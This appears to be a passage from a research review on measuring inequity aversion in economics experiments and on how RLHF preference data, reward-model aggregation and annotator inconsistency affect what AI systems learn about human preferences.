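Under the Fehr–Schmidt formula, a β of 0.331 means that someone who is ahead would pay up to 49 cents to give the other person a dollar. Someone who is behind would pay up to 32 cents to take a dollar away from the other person. Nunnari and Pozzi calculate the second figure as 87 cents, which appears to be a slip. They divide α by 1 − α, but the divisor should be 1 + α, because that is what a dollar of one's own is worth to someone who is behind, since losing it also widens the gap.

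The average α also depends on how the estimates are combined. The mean is 0.33 and the median is 0.12. A model that treats every estimate as a separate observation gives 0.30. The model that gives 0.467 accounts for several estimates coming from the same study, and one paper contributed 21 values of α. The average β varies less, at 0.25, 0.28 or 0.33 depending on the method.

The 95% interval for the average α is 0.302 to 0.642, but the next study's estimate could easily fall outside it, because the standard deviation of the α estimates is 0.65, which is larger than the average. Nunnari and Pozzi attribute 58% of the variation in α to differences between studies and 42% to differences between estimates from the same study. Chance differences between samples explain almost none of it, so larger samples would not make the results agree.

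### Games and individual choices

Part of the variation comes from the difference between games in which both people act and choices that one person makes alone. The weighted averages below come from Nunnari and Pozzi's statistical comparison of the two groups:

| | Games | Individual choices |
|---|---|---|
| α, mean | 0.63 | 0.12 |
| α, median | 0.30 | −0.07 |
| α, weighted average | 0.83 | 0.24 |
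| β, mean | 0.11 | 0.31 |
| β, median | 0.12 | 0.31 |
| β, weighted average | 0.23 | 0.37 |

The higher α in games fits the earlier point that it also captures retaliation there. Based on the weighted averages, someone who is behind would pay up to 45 cents to take a dollar from the other person in a game, but only 19 cents in an individual choice. The 19-cent figure is the better guide to how much people dislike being behind itself. Even that may be too high for a typical study, since at least half of the estimates from individual choices are negative.

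Besides retaliation, Nunnari and Pozzi suggest that people in games see each other as opponents, which could make them both more envious and less generous. For β, they add that people may feel worse about being ahead when they alone determined the outcome, perhaps because of how it makes them look. The comparison isn't an experiment, and the studies that used games also differed from the others in their participants and methods. Many games also can't record a negative α, as the earlier comparison of lists showed.

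### Publication bias

Nunnari and Pozzi found that imprecise estimates with a strongly negative α or a large positive β are missing. Imprecise estimates should scatter evenly around the average if researchers publish whatever they find, so the gap suggests selective publication. Correcting for it lowers the average α to 0.34 (0.19 to 0.49) and raises the average β to 0.40 (0.33 to 0.48).

Both weights stay clearly above zero after the correction, but β is now larger than α. These data therefore give little support to Fehr and Schmidt's assumption that being behind hurts at least as much as being ahead. Even without the correction, Nunnari and Pozzi could not show that the average α is larger than the average β, and α was larger in only 57 of the 140 cases where researchers had estimated both.

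The missing estimates were not necessarily withheld from publication, since some tasks, including Blanco and colleagues', could not have recorded all of them. Nunnari and Pozzi found a jump in the number of results just past the usual threshold for statistical significance, which can be a sign that researchers adjusted their analyses, but few estimates lie near the threshold. Most of the significant results were far beyond it, as expected if the weights really differ from zero. Nunnari and Pozzi conclude that there is no compelling evidence of publication bias.

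### Types of people

An average can describe nobody. One set of estimates from Bruhin, Fehr and Schunk's mixture model, converted to the Fehr–Schmidt sign, divides people into three groups by how they respond to being behind:

| Share of people | α | What they would do when behind |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | −0.16 | pay up to 19 cents to give the other person a dollar |
| 47% | −0.07 | pay up to 7 cents to give the other person a dollar |
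| 12% | 0.44 | pay up to 30 cents to take a dollar away |

Most people in this sample would pay something to help a person who already has more, and a minority would pay considerably more to make that person worse off. These preferences nearly cancel out in the average α of −0.04, which by itself would suggest near indifference.

Inequity aversion is also not a single trait that makes some people dislike both kinds of gap and others neither. The correlation between α and β is 0.04 across Nunnari and Pozzi's 140 pairs of estimates, and several studies of individuals found no clear relationship either.

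### Students and the general population

About three quarters of the studies in the meta-analysis used college students. Epper, Senn and Fehr (2024), in *Social Preferences Across Subject Pools*, compared 65 students in Zurich with 815 people representative of the Swiss population in age, gender and region. Each person made 12 choices among seven ways of dividing money with a stranger. In some choices they could pay to raise the stranger's payoff, and in others they could pay to lower it. An algorithm grouped people who had chosen similarly, without the number of groups being set in advance.

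| Type | General population | Students |
|---|---|---|
| Inequality averse: mostly equalises payoffs | 51% | no such group |
| Altruistic: pays to help those with less, but not to harm those with more | 34% | 45% |
| Mostly selfish | 15% | 55% |

The inequality-averse group, which makes up half of the general population, doesn't appear among the students. But with only 65 students, the algorithm may have failed to detect a small group. If a tenth of students were inequality averse, the sample would contain six or seven of them. The students also took part in a laboratory, while the others answered online, and each point was worth less to them.

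Nine other data sets support the main finding. All used Kerschbamer's Equality Equivalence Test, so the task was similar. Between 7% and 12% of people were inequality averse in the five student samples, compared with 23% in Denmark, 42% in the United States and roughly 65% in Germany. Students seem unusual, although the differences between the three countries are just as striking.

Age and education probably explain much of the gap. In the Swiss data, older people were more averse to both kinds of inequality, and young students were less averse than other young people, especially to being behind. Income made no apparent difference.

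Nunnari and Pozzi, by contrast, found no significant difference between students and other people. Their estimate of α is 0.10 higher for non-students, but the 95% interval for this difference runs from about −0.24 to 0.45, which is too wide to show whether the groups differ. They also compared studies that used different tasks, which could easily hide a difference between the groups. The Swiss comparison is better evidence, despite its small student sample, because it gave both groups the same choices.

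### The same people later

"Stable over time" can mean that a population's average stays the same or that individuals keep their rank within the population. The average weight could stay at 0.33 even if everyone swapped weights with someone else. Only the second kind of stability helps predict what a particular person will do.

Researchers who have looked for stability have generally reported it. Carlsson, Johansson-Stenman and Nam (2014), whose study Fehr, Epper and Senn (2023) cite in *The fundamental properties, stability and predictive power of distributional preferences*, state their conclusion in their title, *Social preferences are stable over long periods of time*. Hedegaard, Kerschbamer and colleagues (2021), who drew on the general Danish population, did the same with *Distributional Preferences Explain Individual Behavior Across Games and Time*.

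Impartial judgements seem to last as well. Hufe and Weishaar (2025), in *Just Cheap Talk?*, asked people to set the monthly earnings of others, between $500 and $5,700. Some choices could apply to a real person, while others were hypothetical. Both gave nearly identical results, and the fairness preferences measured with hypothetical choices were stable over time. The matching results are reassuring for studies like Michaelson's, in which nobody received the scholarships, but they don't address his framing effect.

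However, a measurement that is stable over time can still be subject to the effects described earlier. Someone who always switches halfway down a list would get the same β every year from the same list. To detect this, a researcher has to change the task as well as retest people later.

Changing the task is a harder test of these measures. Blanco and colleagues had the same people play four games and found that inequity aversion predicted the group's overall behaviour better than that of individuals. This can happen when errors in measuring individuals cancel out in the average, or when different motives matter in different games. Yang and colleagues later succeeded in predicting individual choices, which suggests that better measurement helps.

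### A survey instead of choices

Paying people for real choices is expensive, so researchers would like to use a few survey questions instead. Epper and Mitrouchev (2025) developed such a survey in *Measuring Hearts and Minds*. They recruited a representative sample of American adults online and analysed the answers of the 502 who passed three attention checks. Each person made 20 paid choices about dividing money with a stranger and answered 34 candidate questions about altruism, comparing oneself with others and inequality.

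One candidate question asked whether people would give up a little income to drastically reduce the incomes of the most fortunate, which nearly describes a high α. Epper and Mitrouchev then used a machine-learning model to find the questions that best predicted the paid choices. They report that a short, weighted list of questions explains "a reasonably large proportion" of the differences between people.

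That is more encouraging than the weak correlation between satisfaction ratings and choices in *Stated and Revealed Inequality Aversion in Three Subject Pools*. One reason may be that Epper and Mitrouchev selected their questions for how well they predicted choices, whereas the earlier study took its ratings task from previous work.

But a survey calibrated against paid choices will also reproduce any bias in those choices. If a different set of options would have produced a higher α for everyone, the survey's estimates will be too low by the same amount. Researchers can still use the survey to rank people by their aversion to inequality, which is enough if the aim is to explain differences in behaviour.

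### Votes and donations

The most detailed evidence on behaviour outside the laboratory comes from Denmark. For *Inequality aversion predicts support for public and private redistribution* (2024), Epper, Fehr and colleagues invited about 40,000 people aged 20 to 64 to an online experiment, and roughly 9,000 took part. Each made 20 choices about dividing money with a stranger. In one, they could take 212 kroner and leave the stranger 112, accept 188 each, or choose something in between.

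Epper and colleagues ranked people from 1 to 100 within their year of birth, once for aversion to being ahead and once for aversion to being behind. They then asked whether the government should do more to reduce income differences, and looked up in tax records whether people had given to humanitarian charities. These are the differences between people at the top and bottom of each ranking, after adjusting for income, wealth, education, beliefs about the causes of inequality and other characteristics:

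| | Wants more government redistribution | Donated to humanitarian aid |
|---|---|---|
| Aversion to being ahead | about 10 percentage points higher | 8 points higher |
| Aversion to being behind | about 10 points higher | 5.5 points lower |

The opposite signs in the last column are what the theory predicts. A tax on high incomes narrows the gap between a taxpayer and richer people, so it should appeal to anyone who dislikes having less than others. A donation widens that gap because it leaves the donor with less. General kindness or a wish to look good would not, on their own, obviously explain this pattern.

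The effects are sizeable compared with those of other characteristics. Moving from the bottom to the top of the income distribution, for example, raises the chance of donating by only 4.5 percentage points. But the table compares people at opposite ends of the inequality aversion ranking. If the relationship is linear, two people 20 places apart differ by only about 2 percentage points in their chance of supporting redistribution, so the ranking is of little use for predicting one person's opinion. The data also can't show that inequality aversion causes either behaviour, since some unmeasured characteristic could influence both the aversion and the behaviour.

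Epper, Fehr and Senn found that inequality aversion had large effects on how people voted in referendums on cutting the incomes of the rich, while altruism played no significant role. Across redistributive votes in general, both motives mattered most among people with above-median incomes. This may be because poorer voters would support redistribution out of self-interest anyway, so only richer voters have to choose between fairness and their own money.

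### The workplace and other field settings

In other studies, laboratory measures have predicted field behaviour less well. In *On the External Validity of Social Preference Games*, Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez (2019) compared the same people's behaviour in several games and in the field, and found only weak links. In *Do risk, time, and social preferences predict sustainable behavior?*, Nichols, Matt-Navarro and colleagues (2026) combined earlier studies of environmental behaviour. They found that prosocial preferences were a significant predictor, but described the overall relationship between laboratory preferences and sustainable behaviour as "nuanced and modest". The link was stronger when researchers measured preferences in the field or described the choices in terms of real-world effects.

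Measurement error could account for part of this weakness. Suppose people's fairness weights correlate at 0.6 with their general tendency to help others. If half of the variation in each measure is noise, the observed correlation is only 0.3. A single game and a single good deed are both noisy measures, and an experiment with a few hundred people may miss a link that the Danish study, with 20 choices from each of 9,000 people, would detect. However, a researcher who needs to predict one person's behaviour from one game must still rely on the weaker correlation.

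Fehr and Charness are more optimistic and see laboratory and field evidence converging on how unequal wages affect morale and why employees resist wage cuts. In *An agenda for real-world fairness research to inform policy and organizations*, Fehr and Wu (2026) consider it largely settled that people have meaningful preferences for fairness. They cite Breza and colleagues, who introduced pay differences between comparable workers and saw effort and cooperation fall. They also cite Dube and colleagues, who found in administrative data that unequal raises made the disadvantaged workers much more likely to quit.

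These wage studies show that workers as a group react to unfair pay. This is compatible with weak links between games and field behaviour, because the workers who quit need not be those with the highest α in a laboratory game. A manager deciding whether to cut wages needs to know how the group will react, and the studies are good evidence for that even if nobody has measured the workers' α.

Fehr and Wu also explain why a weight from a two-person task may be hard to apply elsewhere. In an experiment, the researcher provides the other person, but at work people may compare themselves with their team, their profession or their own past pay. Fehr and Wu cite evidence that people find inequality among their coworkers considerably more unfair than inequality in society. When people judge a whole income distribution, they seem to focus on the poorest, the richest and those just above or below themselves.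 An α measured with one stranger doesn't show how much weight someone puts on each of these groups.

### Ranking people without knowing the level

A task can put people in the right order and still give every one of them the wrong weight. Suppose one task measures β correctly, while a second halves every β and then adds 0.1. Both can be used to predict who will choose (13, 13) over (20, 0), which takes a β above 0.35:

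| Person | β in the first task | β in the second task | Predicted to choose (13, 13) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.20 | 0.20 | no in both |
| B | 0.40 | 0.30 | yes in the first, no in the second |
| C | 0.60 | 0.40 | yes in both |

The order is the same in both tasks, and so is the correlation between β and any other variable, such as donations. But the two tasks give opposite predictions for B, and the average β falls from 0.40 to 0.30.

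Only participants' rank order matters in a study of whether more averse people are more likely to donate, such as the Danish one. Epper and colleagues got almost the same results when they ranked people by Fehr–Schmidt weights as when they ranked them by the share of their own payoff they had given up. Rank order is also enough to put the most egalitarian participants in one group, or to find out whether older people are more averse than younger ones on the same task.

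Other uses require the level of inequity aversion. An economist designing a bonus scheme has to know whether workers will turn down 5% more pay to avoid falling behind a colleague. A government needs the level if it wants its taxes to reflect how much citizens would sacrifice for equality, as does a developer who wants an AI system to make that trade-off as people do. Researchers also need it to compare two countries if they used different tasks in each.

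Sorting people into types also requires the levels of α and β to be stable across tasks, because the types depend on whether each is above or below zero. If a new task lowers everyone's α by 0.2, the ranking is unchanged, but a person whose α was 0.1 is reclassified from inequality averse to concerned with total welfare. The median α is 0.30 in games and −0.07 in individual choices, so the share of people in each type could depend a good deal on the task.

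Even the ranking of people holds across tasks only if changing the task affects them in a similar way. A choice list that ends too early gives the same weight to everyone who would switch after its last row, so it can't rank them. In an ultimatum game, a vengeful person can get a higher α than someone who more strongly dislikes being behind but doesn't retaliate. In Capraro and Rand's experiments, changing which option was called nice reversed which group was more generous. Before relying on a ranking, a researcher should therefore measure the same people with at least two different tasks and check that the order holds.

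## Does human feedback for AI depend on how the comparisons are set up?

Human feedback for AI clearly depends on the set-up in at least one way, because the standard training method can produce a different result from the same preferences when developers add another answer to the comparison. There is less evidence on how the set-up affects annotators, the people who judge the answers. The wording and format of the question can affect their judgements, but hardly anyone has tested whether the range of answers they see changes which one they prefer.

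### From comparisons to a trained model

Developers use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to make a language model's answers more like the ones people prefer. Xu, Dong and colleagues (2023) describe the usual method in *RLHF and IIA*. Annotators see a prompt with two answers and pick the better one. Developers use these choices to train a reward model, which scores answers. They then adjust the language model so that its answers score highly, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

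The reward model is fitted with the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Here r is the score. This is the logistic formula economists use to estimate fairness weights from noisy choices, with the noise parameter μ fixed at 1. But an economist's utility function has separate terms for α and β, while a reward model is usually a neural network that produces a single number. If annotators care about fairness, this affects the score, but the model has no separate fairness weight to inspect.

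When annotators choose among more than two answers, the formula becomes

P(A) = e^r(A) / (the sum of e^r over all the answers shown)

The probability of A divided by the probability of B is e^(r(A) − r(B)), which doesn't depend on the other answers. This is a strict form of the independence of irrelevant alternatives. Adding a third answer can lower both probabilities, but it can't change their ratio.

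Xu and colleagues show why this is implausible for text. Suppose an AI system guesses people's favourite pet, and half of them prefer the answer "dog" and half prefer "cat", so the two answers get equal scores. If we add "feline" with the same score, the formula predicts that the share choosing "dog" falls from a half to a third. But "feline" means the same as "cat", so people who like dogs have no reason to switch.

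### What plays the part of the choice set?

The researcher writes the options in an experiment about money, but in RLHF the candidate answers usually come from the language model, so the choice set depends on the model. Annotators who compare answers from a better model see a different range of answers, even if the prompts stay the same.

An annotator's judgment of one pair may also depend on the other pairs in the session. Someone who has just read ten poor answers may judge the next one more generously. Range-weighting theories predict no distortion when a person considers two options in isolation, but annotators judge many pairs in a row and may compare across them.

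Annotators may also compare the answers with one that isn't on the screen, such as the one they would have written. This seems more likely to affect ratings than rankings, because a high standard lowers the rating of both answers but may leave their order unchanged. Sometimes the unseen answer is a real option. Xu and colleagues mention systems that suggest replies to a human agent, who can send one of them or write their own. Training data that recorded only the suggestions would leave out one of the agent's options.

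### Wrong assumptions about what someone could have chosen

Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, study what happens when a robot learns from a person's choice but is wrong about which options the person was choosing from. In their example, a shopper notices only an expensive pack of peanuts in flashy packaging and buys it. The robot assumes the shopper also considered a cheaper pack with more peanuts, so it infers that the shopper likes flashy packaging, paying more and getting fewer peanuts.

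Freedman and colleagues sort such errors into five classes, each labeled with a letter and a number. The letter is A if the person could have chosen the best option, and B if that option exists only in the set the robot assumes. The number is 1 if the assumed set only leaves out real options, 2 if it only adds options the person didn't have, and 3 if it does both. There is no B1, because a set that only leaves out options can't contain one the person lacked.

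An example with money shows the difference. Suppose a chooser has a β of 0.6, so (13, 13) is worth 13 to them, (18, 8) is worth 12 and (20, 0) is worth 8. The robot knows the Fehr–Schmidt formula and tries to work out β from one choice:

| Class | Real options | Assumed options | Choice | What the choice shows | What the robot infers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | all three | (13, 13), (20, 0) | (13, 13) | β above 0.5 | β above 0.35 |
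| A2 | (13, 13), (20, 0) | all three | (13, 13) | β above 0.35 | β above 0.5 |
| A3 | (13, 13), (20, 0) | (13, 13), (18, 8) | (13, 13) | β above 0.35 | β above 0.5 |
| B2 | (18, 8), (20, 0) | all three | (18, 8) | β above 0.2 | β between 0.2 and 0.5 |
| B3 | (18, 8), (20, 0) | (13, 13), (18, 8) | (18, 8) | β above 0.2 | β below 0.5 |

In A1, the robot learns less than it could have. In A2, it infers more than the choice justifies but happens to be right. The two rows are mirror images, and Freedman and colleagues prove that such errors cancel out on average if the person chooses the same option from either set and each pair of sets is equally likely to occur either way round. The same argument covers A3. However, a developer who always assumes too few options gets only the A1 errors, which don't cancel out.

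Both B errors lead the robot to rule out the true β of 0.6. B3 is the worst because the option the person chose is the least attractive one in the set the robot assumes, so the robot treats the choice as evidence for the opposite of what the person wants.

Freedman and colleagues tested the classes with simulated people who demonstrated routes across small grids containing lava. They measured how much worse the robot did than it would have done if it had known the real options. The average loss was 0.04 for A1, −0.04 for A2 and almost zero for A3, compared with 0.23 for B2 and 2.06 for B3. The median loss was zero in every class, so the high average for B3 comes from a minority of cases with large losses.

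They suggest assuming a large set of options, which makes A2 more likely and B3 less likely. This is safer but still carries some risk, since B2 errors also come from assuming too many options. The problem should also be smaller in ordinary RLHF, where developers know which two answers they showed, although the simulations didn't include comparisons of this kind.

### When a third answer reverses the result

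Adding an option can change what the trained model favors, even when developers know the options and every annotator is consistent. Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* with a small language model and simulated annotators. Two fifths of the annotators ranked red first, green second and blue last. The other three fifths ranked blue first, red second and green last.

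The trained model almost always answered blue, the majority's choice, when the data contained only red and blue. Adding green to the data made it almost always answer red, even though no annotator had changed their preference between red and blue.

The reversal happens because the reward model has to describe three comparisons with one score for each colour. The last column below gives the shares implied by the Bradley–Terry scores that fit best when each pair is equally common:

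| Comparison | Share in the data | Share implied by the scores |
|---|---|---|
| Red over blue | 40% | 58% |
| Red over green | 100% | 82% |
| Blue over green | 60% | 78% |

Red always beats green, which raises its score, while blue loses to green 40% of the time. The formula can't represent a colour that beats red but does worse than red against green, so it gets the first comparison wrong. The result matches the Borda count, a voting rule that gives an option a point each time a voter ranks it above another. With five voters, red gets 7 points, blue 6 and green 2.

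Maura-Rivero and colleagues consider red the wrong answer because most people prefer blue. Red has some merit, since nobody ranks it last. Two of the five rank blue below even green, perhaps because they strongly dislike it. But a method whose winner depends on whether the developer included green is harder to defend. Maura-Rivero and colleagues propose training the model towards a maximal lottery, a mixture of answers that no other mixture beats in a majority vote. In their simulations, this method chose blue both with and without green.

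Similar answers can cause another kind of reversal when annotators pick one favourite from a longer list. Xu and colleagues asked whether Oppenheimer won a Nobel Prize, and compared short answers from the language model GPT-3.5 with more informative ones from GPT-4. Simulated annotators chose a GPT-4 answer about 70% of the time, whether they saw one answer from each model or three from GPT-4 and one from GPT-3.5. The reward model correctly scored GPT-4's answers higher in the two-answer case, but with four answers it tended to score GPT-3.5's higher and predicted the preferred answer less than half the time.

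The three GPT-4 answers split the vote. If 70% of choices are divided equally among them, each gets about 23%, which is less than the 30% that the single GPT-3.5 answer gets. Under the formula, the answer chosen more often must have the higher score.

Xu and colleagues suggest converting each choice from a longer list into several pairwise choices, though they warn that this may have other flaws. Counting the chosen answer as beating each of the others wouldn't help, because a given GPT-4 answer would then beat the GPT-3.5 answer in 23% of the lists and lose to it in 30%. Asking annotators to rank all four answers would avoid this problem, because the 70% who prefer GPT-4 would put all of its answers above the GPT-3.5 answer.

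The experiment used only one prompt, and GPT-4 took the place of human annotators. Xu and colleagues also say that the flaw isn't pronounced when developers train a reward model on ordinary pairs. The colour simulation shows that pairs can also cause problems, but it used preferences chosen to produce a reversal.

Both results are failures of aggregation, in which the method combines stable preferences badly. In a context effect, a person's preferences change, as when Maus's responders became more willing to accept (16, 4) after he added (18, 2). Developers can tell the two apart by asking the same people to compare the original two answers before and after they see a third. In the colour simulation, 60% would choose blue over red both times. If the share changes by more than chance would explain, the annotators' judgements have shifted, which a better voting rule can't correct.

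### Do annotators have a preference to report?

Some annotations may not reflect any lasting preference. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that developers should check for this before deciding how to combine annotations. They compared ratings that the same person gave to very similar material on a 100-point scale. The two ratings differed by at least 15 points in 20% of pairs from PRISM, a dataset of ratings of AI answers, and in 36% of pairs from PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a prompt is.

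One person rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Another gave the maximum harm rating to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls, and zero to an equivalent request worded differently. Across the PluriHarms pairs that Ghafouri and colleagues judged equivalent, 17% of the rating differences were larger than 30 points.

Of 44 cases in PRISM where someone gave clearly different ratings to exactly the same material, they classified 57% as answers with no preference behind them and 32% as preferences constructed on the spot. These are shares of the inconsistent cases, not of all annotations. The classification also depends on judgement, since a person who rates a greeting at 10 and then at 100 may have no view of it or may have misread the scale.

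Ghafouri and colleagues also found that the less consistent half of the PluriHarms annotators rated prompts about 13 points less harmful on average than the other half. Removing highly inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues take this as evidence that inconsistency is biased towards leniency, but the limits of the rating scale could produce the same pattern. Someone who rates most prompts near 100 has little room to be inconsistent, and random answers to very harmful prompts pull the average down towards 50.

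*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* makes a more modest claim than its title might suggest. The paper accepts that many annotations reflect stable preferences, particularly when one answer is clearly better, and that someone who picks A in 75% of contexts may have a weak but real preference for it. It leaves open how common the problem is and whether filtering out inconsistent annotators would improve reward models. Its data are ratings, so they don't show how often people would reverse a choice between two answers.

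Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested people for what psychologists call choice blindness, the failure to notice that one's choice has been swapped. Fifty people recruited online each compared 20 pairs of AI answers. After some choices, they had to explain their decision while looking at the answer they had supposedly picked, but four times per person they were shown the answer they had rejected. They failed to notice 91% of these 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 people missed all four.

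People who missed a swap may still have had reasons for their original choice. Wu found that 35% of the explanations referred to the answer the person had originally chosen, so those people seem to have remembered their reasons and overlooked the change. Another 21% referred to the swapped answer, as if the person had chosen it. Most of the others were too vague to classify. The swap also came after the choice, so it couldn't have made the recorded choice wrong. Wu acknowledges that ordinary annotation rarely asks for written reasons and that many platforms keep both answers in view.

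In a separate test, Wu trained reward models on an existing dataset after randomly reversing some of its labels. The average score gap between preferred and rejected answers halved when about 16% of the labels were reversed for a small model, and about 33% for a larger one. Yet the small model's accuracy at predicting which answer people preferred fell by only 0.9 percentage points with 10% of the labels reversed, and by 4.5 points with 30% reversed.

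The Bradley–Terry formula helps explain why accuracy holds up. If 73% of people prefer A to B, the formula puts A's score 1 point higher. If 30% of labels are then reversed at random, A still wins 59% of the time, and the difference shrinks to 0.37. Random errors can reverse the order only if they affect more than half of the labels, but a systematic shift could do so with far fewer. For example, if 55% of annotators prefer A and some feature of the display moves 6% of all annotators from A to B, then B leads by 51% to 49%.

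Wu also found that errors did much more damage when they were concentrated in close comparisons. Context probably also affects these comparisons most. But Wu reversed labels directly and didn't measure how many labels context would change in a real annotation task.

### Ratings, choices and a missing experiment

Researchers have studied the format of the question more than the range of answers. In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) collected 1-to-7 ratings of single answers and, separately, choices between pairs of the same answers. The two formats gave different results for 59% of 500 pairs judged by people.

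Most of that disagreement involves ties. In 45% of the pairs, one format produced a tie and the other a winner, while the formats produced opposite winners in only 14%. People also disagree when the format stays the same. Bansal and colleagues found that an annotator's choices agreed with the verdict of three others 63% of the time, if a tie on only one side counts as half an agreement. By the same measure, the results from the two formats agreed equally often. So the 59% disagreement may be due more to ordinary differences between annotators than to the format.

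The evaluation format did affect how two trained systems compared. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on ratings and another on choices, using feedback from an AI system, and had each pick the best of 64 answers. When people judged the results by choosing between answers, the system trained on choices improved on the original model by 11.2 percentage points and the one trained on ratings by 5.3. When people gave ratings, the two systems were almost equal, with improvements of 4.3 and 5.0 points respectively.

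Format also matters for AI judges, which developers increasingly use in place of people. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) reports that the choice between scoring single answers and comparing pairs biases the outcome, and warns that comparing many answers at once risks choice-set effects. Wu cites an experiment by Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2025) in which simple changes in wording or display shifted human annotators' preferences.

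A limited search found no experiment in which human annotators judged the same pairs of answers while the range of other answers they saw varied. Such an experiment would be easy to run. Two groups could compare the same 50 pairs, mixed with weak answers for one group and excellent ones for the other. If the groups' choices on the shared pairs differed, the other answers must have affected them. Without such a test, evidence from choices about money or consumer products is only a rough guide to what would happen with text.

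### Models that allow for context

Developers could replace the Bradley–Terry formula with one in which an answer's score depends on the other answers shown. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *DeepHalo*, build such a model from an older idea in economics:

score of A = its score without context + the effect of each other option + the effect of each pair of other options + …

If all the effects are zero, this is the ordinary logistic model. In the pet example, suppose that "cat" and "feline" each lower the other's score by 0.69, the natural logarithm of 2. When both appear alongside "dog", the model predicts 50% for "dog" and 25% for each of the other two, as it should. If an option makes a better one look more attractive, its effect on the better one's score is positive. A compromise effect needs a term for a pair of options, because an option looks moderate only when there is an extreme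 on each side of it.

The number of terms grows quickly as options are added. With ten options, each has 512 possible terms, one for every combination of the other nine. Zhang and colleagues use a neural network to estimate the effects from the options' features, and they can limit how many options interact at once. They report that the network predicts as well as or better than earlier models.

To fit such a model, developers would have to show annotators the same answers in different sets, and record the earlier pairs in a session if those also affect choices. If annotators only ever see two answers at a time, the data can't show how a third would change their choice.

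Predicting choices in every context also doesn't determine what to train the AI system to do. If people prefer A to B when C is present and B to A when it isn't, the developer has to decide which preference to train on. Zhang and colleagues call the first term an option's intrinsic utility, but annotators always choose from some set of answers, so their choices never reveal that term on its own.

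## Can fairness weights be learned from human feedback, and do laboratory weights carry over?

A developer can learn a fairness weight from people's comparisons of options if the data show how well off each option leaves everyone it affects. Ordinary feedback on AI answers lacks that information. A developer might use laboratory weights instead, but there is little evidence that they apply to other kinds of judgement, and some evidence against using their exact values.

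### What the data have to contain

Pardeshi and colleagues studied how to learn from a policy maker's decisions the value of p, the power mean parameter that sets how much low payoffs count. In their harder version, the data are pairs of options, with every affected person's utility under both options and the policy maker's preference between them. The learner picks the p that best reproduces those preferences. In the easier version, the policy maker gives every option a welfare score, and the learner fits p to the scores.

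They prove that a manageable amount of data is enough in both versions. The amount depends on the number of people affected, d, and on whether the learner already knows how much the policy maker counts each person:

| What the policy maker provides | Each person's importance is known | Each person's importance is unknown |
|---|---|---|
| A welfare score for each option | does not grow with d | grows like d·log d |
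| A choice between two options | grows like log d | grows like d·log d |

If everyone counts equally and the data are choices, going from 2 affected people to 1,000 multiplies the number of comparisons needed by five or six. If the learner must also work out how much each person counts, the factor is more than 3,000. Group size matters because, with many people, the ranking of two options can switch back and forth as p rises, so one comparison may leave several separate ranges of p possible.

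If a share e of the answers is wrong at random, the learner needs about 1/(1 − 2e)² times as much data as it would with no mistakes. That is 2.8 times as much when 20% of answers are wrong and 25 times as much when 40% are. Pardeshi and colleagues also analyse a more realistic case, where mistakes are more common when the two options are almost equally good.

For comparisons with random mistakes, the guarantee covers how well the learner predicts the policy maker's next choice, and a learner can predict well with the wrong p. For instance, every p below 0.5 implies choosing (9, 9) over (16, 4). In the simulations, estimates of p varied more when they came from comparisons than from scores. Pardeshi and colleagues suggest that changing p affects the fit less when p is negative.

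The utilities in these simulations came from a food charity, where Lee and colleagues had modelled how 18 donors, volunteers, recipients and staff valued the organisations that could receive a donation. Pardeshi and colleagues chose a value of p, used it to generate a policy maker's decisions, and tried to recover p from those decisions. The simulations therefore show how the method performs when the policy maker follows a power mean, but not whether any real person does.

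An error in the utilities causes an error in p. For example, if the learner wrongly assumes that utility is the square root of money, it treats a spectator who is indifferent between (25, 1) and (16, 4) as indifferent between (5, 1) and (4, 2). Both pairs sum to 6, so the learner infers a p of 1, which means no aversion to inequality, instead of the correct value of 0.5.

Preference data on text don't even list the people affected. If an annotator compares two answers about how to divide an inheritance, the data record which answer they preferred, but not who would gain or lose from it, or how much.

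### Participants who care about the objective

In most allocation systems, the designer sets the goal and participants report only how much they value the goods. *Participatory Objective Design via Preference Elicitation* (Shirali, Finocchiaro and Abebe, 2024) analyses a system in which participants also report how much they dislike inequality. A standard planner maximises the total value of the goods to the people who receive them, while the planner in the paper's main example maximises the sum of everyone's Fehr–Schmidt utilities. The paper is theoretical, so it shows what a planner could do with people's weights but not how well those weights can be measured.

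The measured values of α and β can change how a planner divides a good. Suppose A values all of the good at 30 and B values all of it at 10. The standard planner gives everything to A, for utilities of (30, 0). Giving A a quarter of the good and B the rest produces equal utilities of (7.5, 7.5). Compared with that equal outcome, giving everything to A adds 15 to total utility and 30 to the gap. The participatory planner subtracts B's α plus A's β for each unit of the gap, so it chooses equality if these add up to more than 0.5.

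Nunnari and Pozzi report mean weights of 0.63 for α and 0.11 for β in games, which add up to 0.74. Their means for individual choices are 0.12 and 0.31, which add up to 0.43. A planner who used the first pair would divide the good equally, and one who used the second would give it all to A.

B also has a reason to exaggerate α. If A's β is 0.31, B gets nothing by truthfully reporting an α of 0.12 but gets 7.5 by claiming 0.20. Shirali and colleagues discuss designs that might elicit honest answers.

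Shirali and colleagues prove that the loss in the standard total grows at most in proportion to the level of inequality aversion, however many people take part. By the participants' own standards, the gain can be much larger than this loss. But one individual can do very badly, with a relative loss that in the worst case grows with the number of participants. The proof assumes that α is at least as large as β and that both are below 0.5. Many people have an α smaller than their β, and the mean α from games is above 0.5.

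A system can also learn from votes without estimating anyone's α or β. In *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI*, Koster and colleagues (2022) trained a redistribution mechanism on human votes, so they didn't have to choose a formula for fairness. However, votes don't show why people prefer a mechanism. If the mechanism also determines the voters' own payoffs, someone who stands to gain from redistribution may vote the same way as someone who dislikes inequality.

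### Asking the public how much the worst-off should count

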